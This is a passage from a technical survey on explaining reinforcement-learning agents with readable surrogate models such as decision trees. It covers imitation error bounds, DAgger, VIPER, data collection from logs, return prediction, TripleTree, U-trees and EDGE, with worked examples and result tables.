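The expected loss is therefore at most $Te \times T = T^2 e$.

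With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100 points. This is the maximum possible loss, so the bound would hold for any surrogate. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, the surrogate would need an error rate of 0.1%. Over 1,000 steps, even with that error rate, the bound would again be no lower than the maximum possible loss.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. A surrogate that is wrong only on the first step of every 100-step episode has an error rate of 1%, but if it can't recover from that mistake, it loses the reward for the whole episode. Errors that are spread out usually do less harm. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. If its error rate is 1% when it receives the correct previous item, it gets about 29 items in 100 wrong when it relies on its own predictions.

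The possible loss depends heavily on whether a mistake can be corrected. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound: if a single mistake loses at most $u$ points when the agent takes over immediately afterwards, the total loss is at most $uTe$, where $e$ is now the error rate on the states that the surrogate visits. If $u$ is 2, a 1% error rate over 100 steps reduces the score by at most 2 points. If one mistake can be fatal, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is as weak as the first.

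In the lane example $u$ is small, because the agent would steer back from 51 centimetres. The surrogate leaves the road because it repeats the same mistake at every step. If the edge is 150 centimetres from the centre, the surrogate passes through 151 positions on the way and agrees with the agent in only 50 of them, or 33%. Agreement measured on the log was 98%. Measuring the 33% requires the agent's actions in states missing from the log.

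### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, gets these answers by relabelling. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty data set and any surrogate.
2. In round $i$, choose each action from the agent with probability $\beta_i$ and from the current surrogate otherwise. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the agent acts alone in the first round.
3. Run this mixture for several episodes of $T$ steps.
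4. Ask the agent for its action in every state that came up, and record each state with the agent's answer, even if the surrogate's action was the one carried out.
5. Add these pairs to the data from all earlier rounds.
6. Train a new surrogate on all the data, and go back to step 2.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the surrogate that does best on validation data.

The first round is ordinary behavioural cloning. In the simplest version, which Ross and colleagues say often works best, the surrogate acts alone from the second round on. In the lane example, the second round adds the 151 positions on the way to the edge of the road, and the agent labels 101 of them "left". The data now contain 111 rows with "left", which is enough to form a leaf, and the new tree steers left beyond 49.5 centimetres, as the agent does.

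Keeping the old data matters because a surrogate trained only on the latest round could forget what to do in states it had just learned to avoid. In the theory of online learning, this rule is called "follow the leader": each round picks the model that would have done best on all the rounds so far. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly $uT$ rounds, at least one of the surrogates loses no more than

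$$uT\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best model in the class on the states from all $N$ rounds. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, which decision trees don't have.

The term $\epsilon_N$ also matters for readable models, because it is small only if one model in the class can fit all these states together. DAgger can't make up for a tree that is too small, and the wider range of states it collects can make the fit harder, because the tree has to use leaves for states the agent never visits. DAgger's benefit also varies by task, as tests of ORCAID without its DAgger step showed.

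### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements alike. VIPER gives each state a weight that depends on how much a mistake there could cost:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V$ and $Q$ are the agent's own value and action-value. The weight is the difference between following the agent and taking the worst possible action first. For the corridor robot with a discount factor of 0.9, the weights are:

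| Cell | Value of going right | Value of going left | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 2 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

A mistake in cell 1 leads to the poor exit, while a mistake in cell 2 or 3 mostly causes delay. Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if a wrong action there loses all later reward, for example when a balanced pole falls over.

The algorithm has six steps:

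1. Start with an empty data set, and let the agent itself act in the first round.
2. Run the latest policy for $M$ episodes, and label every state with the agent's action.
3. Add the labelled states to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from all the data, picking each row with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Train a decision tree on this set with CART, and go back to step 2.
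6. After $N$ rounds, return the tree that does best in cross-validation.

Only step 4 differs from the simplest version of DAgger. If the data held one row for each corridor cell, the row for cell 1 would make up about 63% of the draws. With rows drawn this way, CART needs no changes.

The weights are justified by a lemma about the return gap, the difference between what the agent earns and what the surrogate earns. Define the loss of the surrogate $\hat\pi$ in state $s$ as

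$$\ell(s,\hat\pi) = V(s) - Q(s,\hat\pi(s))$$

This is the return the agent would lose by taking the surrogate's action once and then following its own policy. By the lemma, the expected sum of these losses over the states the surrogate visits equals the return gap. Each term accounts for replacing one of the agent's actions with one of the surrogate's, so the sum accounts for replacing them all.

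Bastani and colleagues prove this without discounting, but it also holds with discounting if the losses are discounted too. For example, a corridor surrogate that always goes left loses 1.71 in cell 2 and then 6.1 in cell 1. The second loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to $0.9 \times 6.1 = 5.49$, and the total is 7.2. This equals the gap between the agent's return of 9 and the surrogate's return of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

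The weight $w(s)$ is never smaller than the loss from a disagreement, because it is computed for the worst action. A low weighted error therefore guarantees a small return gap. For a version of DAgger with a convex weighted loss, Bastani and colleagues prove a bound of $T\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is now a weighted error and the factor $u$ no longer appears. Suppose that over 100 steps a mistake in one critical state loses 100 points and any other mistake loses at most 1. If a surrogate is always right in the critical state and wrong 1% of the time elsewhere, the main term is $100 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 100$ in DAgger's bound and about 1 in the weighted bound.

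The method is a heuristic for decision trees, since their loss isn't convex. It also needs action-values. For agents that don't compute them, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities. This gives a high weight to states where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others, which aren't always the states where mistakes lose a lot of reward.

### Copying more and earning less

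Bastani and colleagues also construct an environment in which the policy that copies more actions earns less reward. In one version, the agent starts in the middle of a row of 19 cells. The right-hand end has a reward of 29.5 and the left-hand end has none. Eight cells to the left of the start, a side door leads down to a reward of 30, which the agent takes.

Suppose the analyst can choose only between "always left" and "always right", each of which makes ten choices before the episode ends. "Always left" matches the agent on nine of them, but it walks past the door and earns no reward. "Always right" matches the agent on only one, at the far end where no other move is possible, but it earns 29.5. "Always left" therefore has fewer disagreements with the agent, even though "always right" has the lower exact loss $\ell$.

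VIPER's weights would not change the choice of "always left" here. Trying to go through a door that isn't there ends the episode with no reward, so the worst action lowers the return by 30 in every cell except the two ends. All the mistakes therefore get the same weight. The example supports using the exact loss, for which VIPER's weight is only an upper bound.

It is also unclear which policy is the better surrogate. "Always right" earns nearly the same return by doing the opposite of the agent. It would be the better choice for replacing the agent, but "always left" would be more useful for understanding it, with a warning that this policy is badly wrong in one cell.

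The weights did help on Atari Pong. Bastani and colleagues trained trees with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score:

| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Both methods could query the agent in new states, so the difference probably comes from the weighting. But the tree with the perfect score is far too long to read at a glance, and weighting doesn't make every policy compact. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 96% of the agent's reward.

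### When the surrogate's class contains the agent's policy

For a long time, the $T^2$ bound was a standard argument for relabelling. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning from a log can avoid this quadratic growth in error with episode length if the agent is deterministic and the surrogate's class contains the agent's policy.

There are about $e^{142}$ decision trees with 16 leaves, 10 features, 100 possible thresholds per feature and four actions. Suppose that one of them is exactly the agent's policy, and that the analyst picks any tree that fits every row of 1,450 logged episodes. A tree that disagrees with the agent somewhere in at least 10% of episodes fits them all with probability at most $0.9^{1450}$, which is less than $e^{-145}$. The probability that at least one such tree fits them all is therefore at most $e^{142} \times e^{-145}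 = e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

With 95% confidence, the chosen tree matches the agent at every step in at least 90% of episodes, and it loses at most 10% of the largest possible return. This bound doesn't depend on episode length because it is based on the share of episodes that contain any mistake. The older argument used the error rate per step, and an error rate of 1% per step could mean a mistake in every episode.

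Foster and colleagues prove a more general result for surrogates that output probabilities, trained to minimise the log loss, which is the cross-entropy with the logged actions. If the return lies between 0 and $R$, the class $\Pi$ has $|\Pi|$ members and the log has $n$ episodes, then with probability $1 - \delta$

$$\text{return gap} \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The standard bound for cloning by counting mismatches has an extra factor of $T$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not increase the imitators' shortfall, measured on a scale that doesn't depend on episode length.

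Foster and colleagues also prove that relabelling can't improve on this result in general, even where the agent can easily recover from mistakes, though it can help with particular classes of policies, such as those with a separate rule for each time step. A stochastic agent is harder to copy, because the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. If every step can earn a point, the number of episodes needed to keep the loss below a fixed number of points can again grow with $T^2$.

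An analyst can partly check the main condition, that some tree of the chosen size computes the agent's policy. If no such tree fits the log exactly, the policy is either stochastic or not a tree of that size. None of Sieusahai and Guzdial's Atari trees matched every action, so they fail this check. An exact fit doesn't prove that the condition holds, because a tree can match every logged action and still differ from the agent in states missing from the log. A neural network with thousands of parameters is unlikely to compute exactly the same policy as a tree with 16 leaves.

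### When no readable model fits exactly

Under misspecification, every surrogate makes some mistakes, and the training method determines which ones. Suppose an agent uses a speed boost on 10% of its steps, where it hardly matters, and brakes at a cliff edge on 1% of them. A tree with a single split can reproduce only one of these behaviors. Copying the boost gives an error rate of 1%, compared with 10% for copying the braking, so ordinary cloning produces a surrogate that boosts correctly but drives over the cliff.

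In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how far cloning can fall short of the best model in the class. They mainly study language models, but they prove their central results for imitation in general. They compare two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole episodes, which is 0 if the policies produce the same episodes equally often.

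If the best model in the class has a squared distance of $d$ from the agent, cloning with the log loss can return a model whose squared distance is of order $Td$, however much data there is. For example, with $d = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the squared distance could be about 0.1. Its square root is an upper limit on the share of the maximum return that can be lost, so that limit rises from about 3% to about 32%.

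Even for this guarantee, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that no surrogate in the class gives a near-zero probability to an action the agent may take. An ordinary tree violates this assumption because it stores one action per leaf and gives every other action a probability of zero, so a single mismatch makes the log loss infinite. The analyst can instead store probabilities in the leaves and keep them all above some minimum. If the log includes the agent's own probabilities, another remedy is to mix a little of them into the surrogate's during training.

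Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid the factor $T$ in general, even with full knowledge of the agent's policy. Their proof uses a class of models with a separate rule for each time step, in a case where the best model's squared distance is only $2^{-T}$. It doesn't show that a tree with one set of rules for all steps and a noticeable error must do so badly. Rohatgi and colleagues also describe a method that removes the factor $T$ by comparing the probabilities of whole episodes, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

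In the cliff example, the log doesn't show which mistake matters, because the agent always brakes. For this reason, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that a learner that can't copy everything has to interact with the environment to find out which mistakes are serious. VIPER gets this information from the agent's action-values.

Action-values aren't always enough, however. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a result by Jia and others about environments that may have up to $2^T$ candidate policies, where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. A learner may need about that many queries to find a good policy, even if each query returns one of the agent's action-values or the result of trying an action in a simulator. For a 20-step episode, that is about a million queries.

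Such environments are extreme, and Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a condition that excludes them. Some policy in the class must be able to gain nearly as much reward in the states the agent visits as the best available actions would, though not necessarily with the same actions. Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between learning a reward function from the log and training a policy to maximise it, starting from logged states. When the condition holds, the part of its loss that comes from misspecification grows only in proportion to $T$. But GUITAR needs a simulator that can start from any logged state, and it is designed to match the agent's return, which a policy could do while behaving quite differently, as in the example with the side door.

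### When actions are continuous

Foster and colleagues' argument relies on the surrogate choosing exactly the same actions as the agent. But when the action is a steering angle, even an excellent surrogate will be slightly off at almost every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that such small errors can grow exponentially.

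In their first result, Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems that look easy. The agent is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, so the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly, both with the agent in control and with no control at all. The person training the surrogate doesn't know how the environment works. Over $T$ steps, any smooth, deterministic surrogate can have an error of about $1.05^T$ times the error achievable on the agent's states, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, the factor is about 130.

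The proof uses two environments, each with its own agent, that produce identical logs. A small error takes the surrogate in a direction that the log doesn't cover. To correct the error, the surrogate would have to react one way in the first environment and the opposite way in the second, and the wrong reaction makes the error grow. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't match the logged actions.

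Simchowitz and colleagues tested this construction experimentally. As they trained an ordinary neural-network imitator, its error on held-out data fell while its performance in the environment got worse, so testing the surrogate on held-out rows of the log would have missed the decline. Random actions did better than any learned policy.

This result does not apply to decision trees, because their output jumps at every split. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a policy with many such jumps that works on a simplified version of the problem, but they designed it for that purpose, and nothing suggests that CART would find it.

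A second result covers every kind of surrogate, including trees, for systems that are unstable without the agent, such as a balanced pole. In the worst case, the error doubles at each step, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten steps. The proof requires at least 24 state variables for a ten-step episode, so it doesn't cover pole balancing, which has four.

### Three ways to collect the data

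In *Sample-based Rule Extraction*, Engelhardt and colleagues suspected that the pendulum agent's policy was too complex for a small tree. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, looked into the failure and found a problem with the data. A good agent quickly brings the pendulum upright and keeps it there, so most rows of the log are nearly identical and large regions have no rows. They compared three ways of collecting 30,000 rows:

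- **Episodes** uses only states from the agent's own runs.
- **Bounding box** finds the range of each feature in those runs, widens it, picks random states inside the resulting box and asks the agent for its action in each.
- **Iterative** starts with 20,000 rows from the agent's runs. It then adds 1,000 rows at a time from runs of the best tree so far, labelled by the agent, much as in DAgger.

The table gives the smallest depth at which an oblique tree reached the score required to solve each task. The experimenters tried depths up to 10.

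| Task | Episodes | Bounding box | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | over 10 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole swing-up | over 10 | over 10 | 7 |
| Lunar Lander | over 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 1 | 1 (unstable) | 1 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 |

On Lunar Lander, no tree trained only on the agent's episodes succeeded, but a tree with three splits did once the data included other states. The benefit of adding states depended on the kind of tree. With ordinary axis-aligned trees, the iterative method reduced the required depth on only one task, Pendulum.

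Some of the random states in the bounding box can't occur in the environment, and others never occur in practice. On Mountain Car, the network had learned arbitrary actions in a region that the agent never visits, and the trees wasted splits on copying them. These splits describe the network correctly but are irrelevant to how the agent drives the car.

Only the first method can work from an existing log. The bounding box method has to query the agent, and the iterative method also needs the environment. Even with the first method, Engelhardt and colleagues trained ten oblique trees each time and kept the one that got the highest reward when they ran it, so someone with only a log might get worse results than those in the table.

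### When there is only a log

An analyst who can't query the agent may still be able to get more varied logs in future by asking the operators to start it from unusual states or run it in a wider range of conditions. Logs from the agent's training contain many more mistakes, but they record the choices of earlier versions of the agent, so their actions may be the wrong labels for a surrogate of the current one. With an existing log, the analyst can at least remove some of the near-identical rows, so that thousands of routine steps don't outweigh the rare corrections.

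Another option is to add noise while the agent runs. If random gusts sometimes pushed the toy car to 80 centimetres, the log would show the agent steering back from there. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the logged states are spread out smoothly enough, which random noise in the actions can achieve. The result assumes that the agent keeps the system stable and that both the agent and the surrogate are smooth, so it covers a linear formula but not a tree. The log should record the action the agent chose as well as the noisy one carried out, because otherwise the surrogate learns from the wrong labels.

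If the log can't be widened, the surrogate can still flag states that are far from its data. The simplest check is whether each feature lies within its logged range, but this misses unusual combinations. The pendulum log contains upright positions and high speeds but never both together, so an upright pendulum moving fast would pass. Measuring the distance to the nearest logged state, with the features on a common scale, would catch it. To set a distance threshold, the analyst can hold out some episodes, measure how far their states are from the rest of the log and flag any new state that is further away than 99% of them.

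A flag indicates only a lack of evidence about what the agent does in that state. The surrogate may still match the agent's action far from any logged state, and it may choose a different action near a logged state if the agent's policy changes sharply there. The distance also excludes unlogged variables.

The surrogate can also return "no data" instead of an action in flagged states. For the corridor robots, it would give "right" in cells 2 and 3 and "no data" in cell 1, where the two robots differ. A reader loses little from this, but a surrogate that has to control something needs a fallback. If the original agent takes over in those states, the return no longer measures the surrogate alone. Abstaining can also inflate the measured agreement, since a surrogate could skip all the difficult states, so the analyst should report the share of states it answered alongside its accuracy on those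 states.

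## Predicting rewards and returns from the log

A tree fitted to an agent's actions shows what the agent does, but not how well it performs. To assess performance, an analyst can use the logged rewards as labels, so that the surrogate predicts how much reward the agent will receive, or as inputs, to see which actions went with good results.

### Rewards, returns and action-values

Suppose an episode has three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. A reward predictor estimates the reward of a single step, so these three numbers are its labels. A return predictor estimates the discounted sum of rewards from that step onward, which is easiest to compute backwards from the end of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 1 at the last step, $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ at the second and $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ at the first. An action-value predictor uses the same labels as a return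 predictor, but takes both the state and the action as inputs.

A reward predictor describes the environment. Leaving the corridor on the right earns 10 points whichever robot does it, so the logs of two different robots should give the same predictor wherever they overlap. Rare rewards can make such a model look better than it is. If a game awards one point every 1,000 steps, a model that always predicts 0 is right 99.9% of the time.

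A return predictor describes one agent in one environment, so a predictor trained on an old log goes out of date when either changes. The robot that always steps right earns a return of 9 from cell 2. A robot that steps back from cell 3 one time in five earns 8.59 on average from cell 2, although the exit rewards are the same. If the right-hand exit gave 5 points instead of 10, the first robot's return would fall to 4.5 with no change in its policy.

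The analyst also has to check that the returns are complete. If the recording stops while an episode is still running, the last rows get returns that are too low. For example, an agent that earns one point at every step forever has a value of 100 when the discount factor is 0.99, but a row with only 50 steps left in the recording gets a return of about 39.5.

### Actions the agent never takes

To judge whether the agent should have acted differently, an analyst needs action-values for the alternatives. But the log of the robot that always steps right, for example, contains no leftward steps. The action is the same in every row, so a tree trained on this log can't split on it. The tree therefore predicts a return of 9 from cell 2 for both directions, although the true return for going left is 7.29.

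Using such predictions to look for better actions is riskier still. *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression* (Koirala and Fleming, 2024) describes the problem for offline reinforcement learning. A search for the action with the highest predicted value tends to find actions whose value the model overestimates, and without new data nothing corrects the error.

Occasional random actions make it easier to compare actions using the log. The robot that sometimes steps back from cell 3 earns an average return of 7.73 after doing so and 10 after stepping right, and both figures can be estimated from its log. But such a comparison is misleading if the agent's choice depends on something the log leaves out. Suppose a car brakes hard only when a pedestrian steps into the road, and the log doesn't record pedestrians. Hard braking will then come before many of the worst returns,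 even though it was the right thing to do.

A single value also doesn't show when the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.9, a return of 0.81 could be one point two steps from now or 0.81 points at once. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) breaks a value down into the outcome expected at each future step, up to a chosen horizon. Its method is off-policy, which means it can learn about one way of acting from data in which the agent acted differently. It can therefore also compare the agent's choice with actions the agent would reject, as long as the data contain those actions.

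### One tree for actions, returns and changes of state

TripleTree, Bewley and Lawry's log-only method, uses a single tree to predict the action, the return from that step onward and the change in state, $D_t = S_{t+1} - S_t$. The program adds the last two to each row of the log as labels before growing the tree. Each leaf stores an action, an average return and an average change in state.

A good split should make all three labels less mixed. The program measures the impurity of actions in the usual way, by Gini impurity or variance, and that of returns by variance. (The Gini formula printed in the paper would give negative values for most groups, evidently because of a misprint.) For changes of state, the program adds up the variances of all the features, each divided by the feature's standard deviation in the whole log. This reduces the influence of features that change by large amounts,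 though only dividing by the variance would put all features on the same scale.

The score of a split combines the three reductions in impurity:

$$Q^* = \theta_A \frac{\Delta_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{\Delta_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{\Delta_D}{I_D}$$

Here $\Delta_A$, $\Delta_V$ and $\Delta_D$ are the reductions in impurity for action, return and change of state, and $I_A$, $I_V$ and $I_D$ are the impurities of the log before any split. The analyst chooses the weights $\theta$. Weights of (1, 0, 0) give an ordinary policy tree, (0, 1, 0) a return predictor and (0, 0, 1) a model of how the state changes.

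For example, a toy car's log has four rows, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from a wall. The car brakes at 1 and 2 and accelerates at 3 and 4. At distance 1 it brakes too late and crashes, for a return of 0, while the other three rows have a return of 10. Leaving changes of state aside, each possible split removes these shares of the impurity:

| Threshold | Action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 100% |
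| 2.5 | 100% | 33% |
| 3.5 | 33% | 11% |

A policy tree splits at 2.5 and puts distances 1 and 2 in the same leaf, because the car brakes at both. With weights of 0.2 for action and 0.6 for return, the split at 1.5 scores 0.67 and the split at 2.5 scores 0.4. The tree then splits first at 1.5, separating distance 1, where braking no longer helps.

At each step, TripleTree splits the leaf with the highest product of weighted impurity and number of rows, and it stops at a fixed number of leaves. With a small limit, it therefore makes its few splits where the labels are most mixed.

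### Movement between leaves

The program also works out how the agent moves from one leaf to another. For each leaf $L$ it counts visits, where a visit is an unbroken run of rows in that leaf:

$$P_L(L') = \frac{\text{visits to } L \text{ that end with a move to } L'}{\text{all visits to } L}$$

It also stores the average length of the visits that end in each move. Suppose a log passes through leaves A, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, C. It contains three visits to A, two of which lead to B and one to C, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The average stay is 2.5 steps before a move to B and 1 step before a move to C. Counting rows instead of visits would give the longest visit three times the weight of the shortest.

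Bewley and Lawry use these probabilities to simulate journeys between two chosen leaves. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the most probable sequence of leaves, and a second procedure draws a path through them that follows the average changes of state. The agent may never have taken the whole path. This helps answer questions about rare journeys, but the probabilities depend only on the current leaf, not on how the agent got there. If every car that enters a leaf from the west leaves to the east, and every car that enters from the east leaves to the west, the tree may still show cars turning back halfway.

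### Three kinds of explanation

The leaves also supply explanations in words, which Bewley and Lawry illustrate with a simulated car that can speed up or slow down by 0.001 per step:

- A **factual** explanation lists the boundaries of the leaf that contains the current state. The car accelerates because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed between 0.021 and 0.045.
- A **counterfactual** explanation gives a small change of state that would lead to a different action. The car would slow down if its speed were at least 0.045. To find such a change, the program considers how many features have to change and how far the new state is from the old one.
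- A **temporal** explanation gives the reason for a change between two consecutive steps. The car switched from accelerating to slowing down because its position passed 1.48. Its speed had changed too, but the program leaves out changes that weren't needed for the switch.

The same methods can explain returns. In one state, the predicted return would drop to 0.3 or less if the position were at least 2.64 and the speed at least 0.024. All these statements are exact for the tree, but the agent's own thresholds may be different.

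### The road experiment

The car drives on a straight road with a wall at each end, and its state is just its position and speed. Hitting a wall ends the episode with a fixed reward or penalty, and every other step gives a reward or penalty proportional to the speed. Bewley and Lawry set up four versions with different rewards, computed the best policy for each and recorded 10,000 steps of driving. They then grew trees with up to 200 leaves, using various weights.

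For each of the three labels, the lowest error came from a tree that considered only that label. A tree with equal weights came very close on actions and changes of state, but needed more leaves to do so. The gap was larger on returns, because in parts of the state space the return varies a lot while the car does the same thing, as in the example of late braking. Trees that considered only changes of state also predicted actions well, which was almost guaranteed in this environment because the car's action is exactly the change in its speed.

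Bewley and Lawry tried 21 sets of weights to find a compromise. For each set, they compared the tree's three errors with those of a single-leaf tree and looked at the worst of the three ratios. The ratio for returns was usually the worst, so they raised the weight on returns and settled on 0.2 for actions, 0.6 for returns and 0.2 for changes of state. These weights suit this road and this criterion, and an analyst who mainly wants to predict actions would choose others.

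With two features, every leaf is a rectangle that can be drawn on a map and coloured by action, return or any other stored quantity. In one version, the map showed an isolated region of states near the right-hand wall where the car accelerates towards the wall. A crash is unavoidable from these states and gives no reward, while speed is rewarded, so accelerating increases the return. This behaviour would look like a fault on a map that showed only actions.

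### The lunar lander

Bewley and Lawry then studied a trained deep agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The state has eight features, including position, speed, tilt and whether each leg touches the ground, and the agent controls a main engine and a side engine. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. They grew trees on 100,000 steps with equal weights and chose one with 450 leaves, based on its errors on held-out data. The errors did not fall close to zero, and changes of state were especially hard to predict.

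The tree nevertheless showed that the agent earned higher returns when it came in from the left, even though the task is symmetrical. It also took a straighter route from that side. Simulated paths from the right were wider and sometimes missed the landing zone, so the craft then had to move along the ground, which greatly reduced its reward. The craft returned smoothly to upright when tilted to the left but tended to overshoot when tilted to the right. A policy tree might have shown different engine settings on the two sides, but it would not have shown that returns were lower on one of them.

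The maps average over whichever of the eight features aren't on their axes, which weakens this evidence. If the craft arrived faster from the right in this log, the map would show lower returns on that side even for a symmetrical policy. The overshooting is harder to explain this way, though it comes from the same tree. Starting the agent from mirrored positions and comparing the returns would show whether the policy itself is asymmetrical.

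### Copying the agent's own action-values

An analyst who can read the agent's action-values doesn't have to estimate them from returns. Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, train one tree per action to predict the value the agent's network gives that action. Each tree starts as a single leaf with a linear formula, which the program adjusts as new data arrive. When adjusting the formula no longer helps enough, the program splits the leaf at the threshold that makes the action-values vary least within the new leaves. The surrogate then acts by computing a value for every action and choosing the action with the highest value.

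These labels are the network's estimates of action-values and may be wrong, whereas logged returns record what the agent actually received. A surrogate of the network therefore shows the values on which the agent bases its choices, including those of the actions it rejects. For example, in one region of Mountain Car, where the car has almost stopped on the left-hand slope, the tree gives values for pushing left, pushing right and not pushing, with pushing right the highest at −29.4.

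Liu and colleagues collected data in two ways. In "experience training" they recorded states and actions while the agent was still learning, then labelled them with the finished agent's values. In "active play" they ran the finished agent, with random actions that became rarer over time. They compared their method with CART and with M5, an older algorithm that can also fit a linear formula in each leaf. The errors below are average differences from the network's action-values, and for the rewards higher is better:

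| Model | Mountain Car: error | Mountain Car: reward | Cart Pole: error | Cart Pole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | – | −126 | – | 176 |
| CART | 0.28 | −157 | 16.0 | 101 |
| M5, linear leaves | 0.18 | −179 | 19.1 | 50 |
| U-tree, experience training | 0.47 | −155 | 13.8 | 146 |
| U-tree, active play | 0.48 | −150 | 14.2 | 148 |

On Mountain Car, M5 copied the action-values most closely but earned the least reward. Liu and colleagues think this is because CART and M5 fit the whole history equally, including the many poor states from early in training, whereas their own method gives more weight to recent data.

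A more general reason is that the surrogate's choice depends on which action it predicts has the highest value, not on how accurate the predicted values are. In cell 1 of the corridor, the robot trained with a discount factor of 0.4 has action-values of 1.6 for right and 2 for left, so it goes left. A surrogate that predicts 1.85 for right and 1.75 for left is off by only 0.25 on each, but it goes right. A surrogate that predicts 101.6 for right and 102 for left is off by 100 on each, but it goes left, as the robot does.

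Something close to this happened in a later test. Green and Sheppard (2024), in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, trained two versions of each agent that scored about the same but differed in how well they coped with noise. They then trained U-trees on each version by active play, with and without pruning. The ranges cover the different kinds of pruning:

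| Agent | Error in action-values | Surrogate's score | Agent's score | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, less robust | 1.1–3.3 | 15–19 | 500 | 21 |
| Cart Pole, more robust | 1.3–1.6 | 54–75 | 500 | 21 |
| Mountain Car, less robust | 131–158 | −200 | −147 | −200 |
| Mountain Car, more robust | 462–497 | about −154 | −141 | −200 |

On Mountain Car, the surrogates with the larger errors played almost as well as the agent, and the others did no better than random actions. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true action-value can be below −100. Errors of more than 460 mean that the network's values, the tree's or both were far outside the possible range, though they must still have ranked the actions mostly correctly.

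Green and Sheppard suggest that the failed surrogates drifted into states for which the less robust agents had not learned a reliable policy. They also found that pruning the finished trees either reduced their errors or left them about the same, but had mixed effects on play. On Cart Pole, pruning reduced one group of trees from an average of 121 leaves to 64 and cut the error from 3.3 to 1.2, but the score fell slightly.

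### Which steps decided the result

Someone investigating a lost game may want to know when it was lost. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, train a model to predict the final reward of a whole episode and read from it how much each step mattered. It needs only logged states, actions and rewards, and works as follows:

1. A recurrent neural network reads the episode in order and produces a list of numbers for each step.
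2. A small network turns the last of these lists into a summary of the whole episode.
3. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes similar predictions for similar inputs, turns each step into a single number $f_t$. It takes into account how similar the steps are and how similar the episodes are.
4. The predicted reward is a weighted sum, $\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t$, and a large weight $w_t$ marks an important step.

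Only the last stage is readable. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode, so step 150 is equally important in all of them. To explain a single episode, the method adds steps that are strongly correlated with the important ones. A variant uses another neural network to calculate separate weights for each episode.

A step can have a high weight even if it didn't decide the outcome. The recurrent network carries information forward, so $f_t$ can reflect anything that happened up to step $t$. A step may also help predict the result because the result is already visible. In a lost game of Pong, EDGE marked the last few steps, in which the agent misses the ball. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the agent was out of position, but the mistake that put it there must have come earlier.

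For this reason, their tests on the agent itself are more informative. They replayed a recorded episode up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, took random actions during that run and then let the agent finish the game. If $p_l$ is the length of the run as a share of the episode, and $p_d$ is the change in final reward as a share of the largest possible change, the score is

$$\log p_l - \log p_d$$

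and lower is better. If random actions during 5% of an episode change the reward by half the maximum, the score is $\log(0.05/0.5) \approx -2.3$. EDGE had the best scores in all three games tested. Unlike the training, this test needs both the agent and the environment.

In another test, Guo and colleagues found the 30 steps that were most often important in games the agent had won, and made it act randomly at those steps in new games. In Pong, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points when four other methods chose the steps. In two simulated contests between robots, their method lowered the win rate by only about two points more than the best of the other methods. They also tried to repair the agent by finding better actions for the important steps of lost games, but this raised its win rate by less than three points in each game.

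*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (2024) points out that EDGE depends on a learned predictor and can measure a step's importance only for the final reward. Its own method uses the agent's policy and the known rules of the environment to work out what would have followed from a different action, so it can measure a step's importance for other outcomes too. Saulières observes that some other methods for finding the important parts of an episode also use the environment's own functions. Someone with only a log has neither the policy nor the rules, so they have to rely on prediction.

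### Explaining risk from a log

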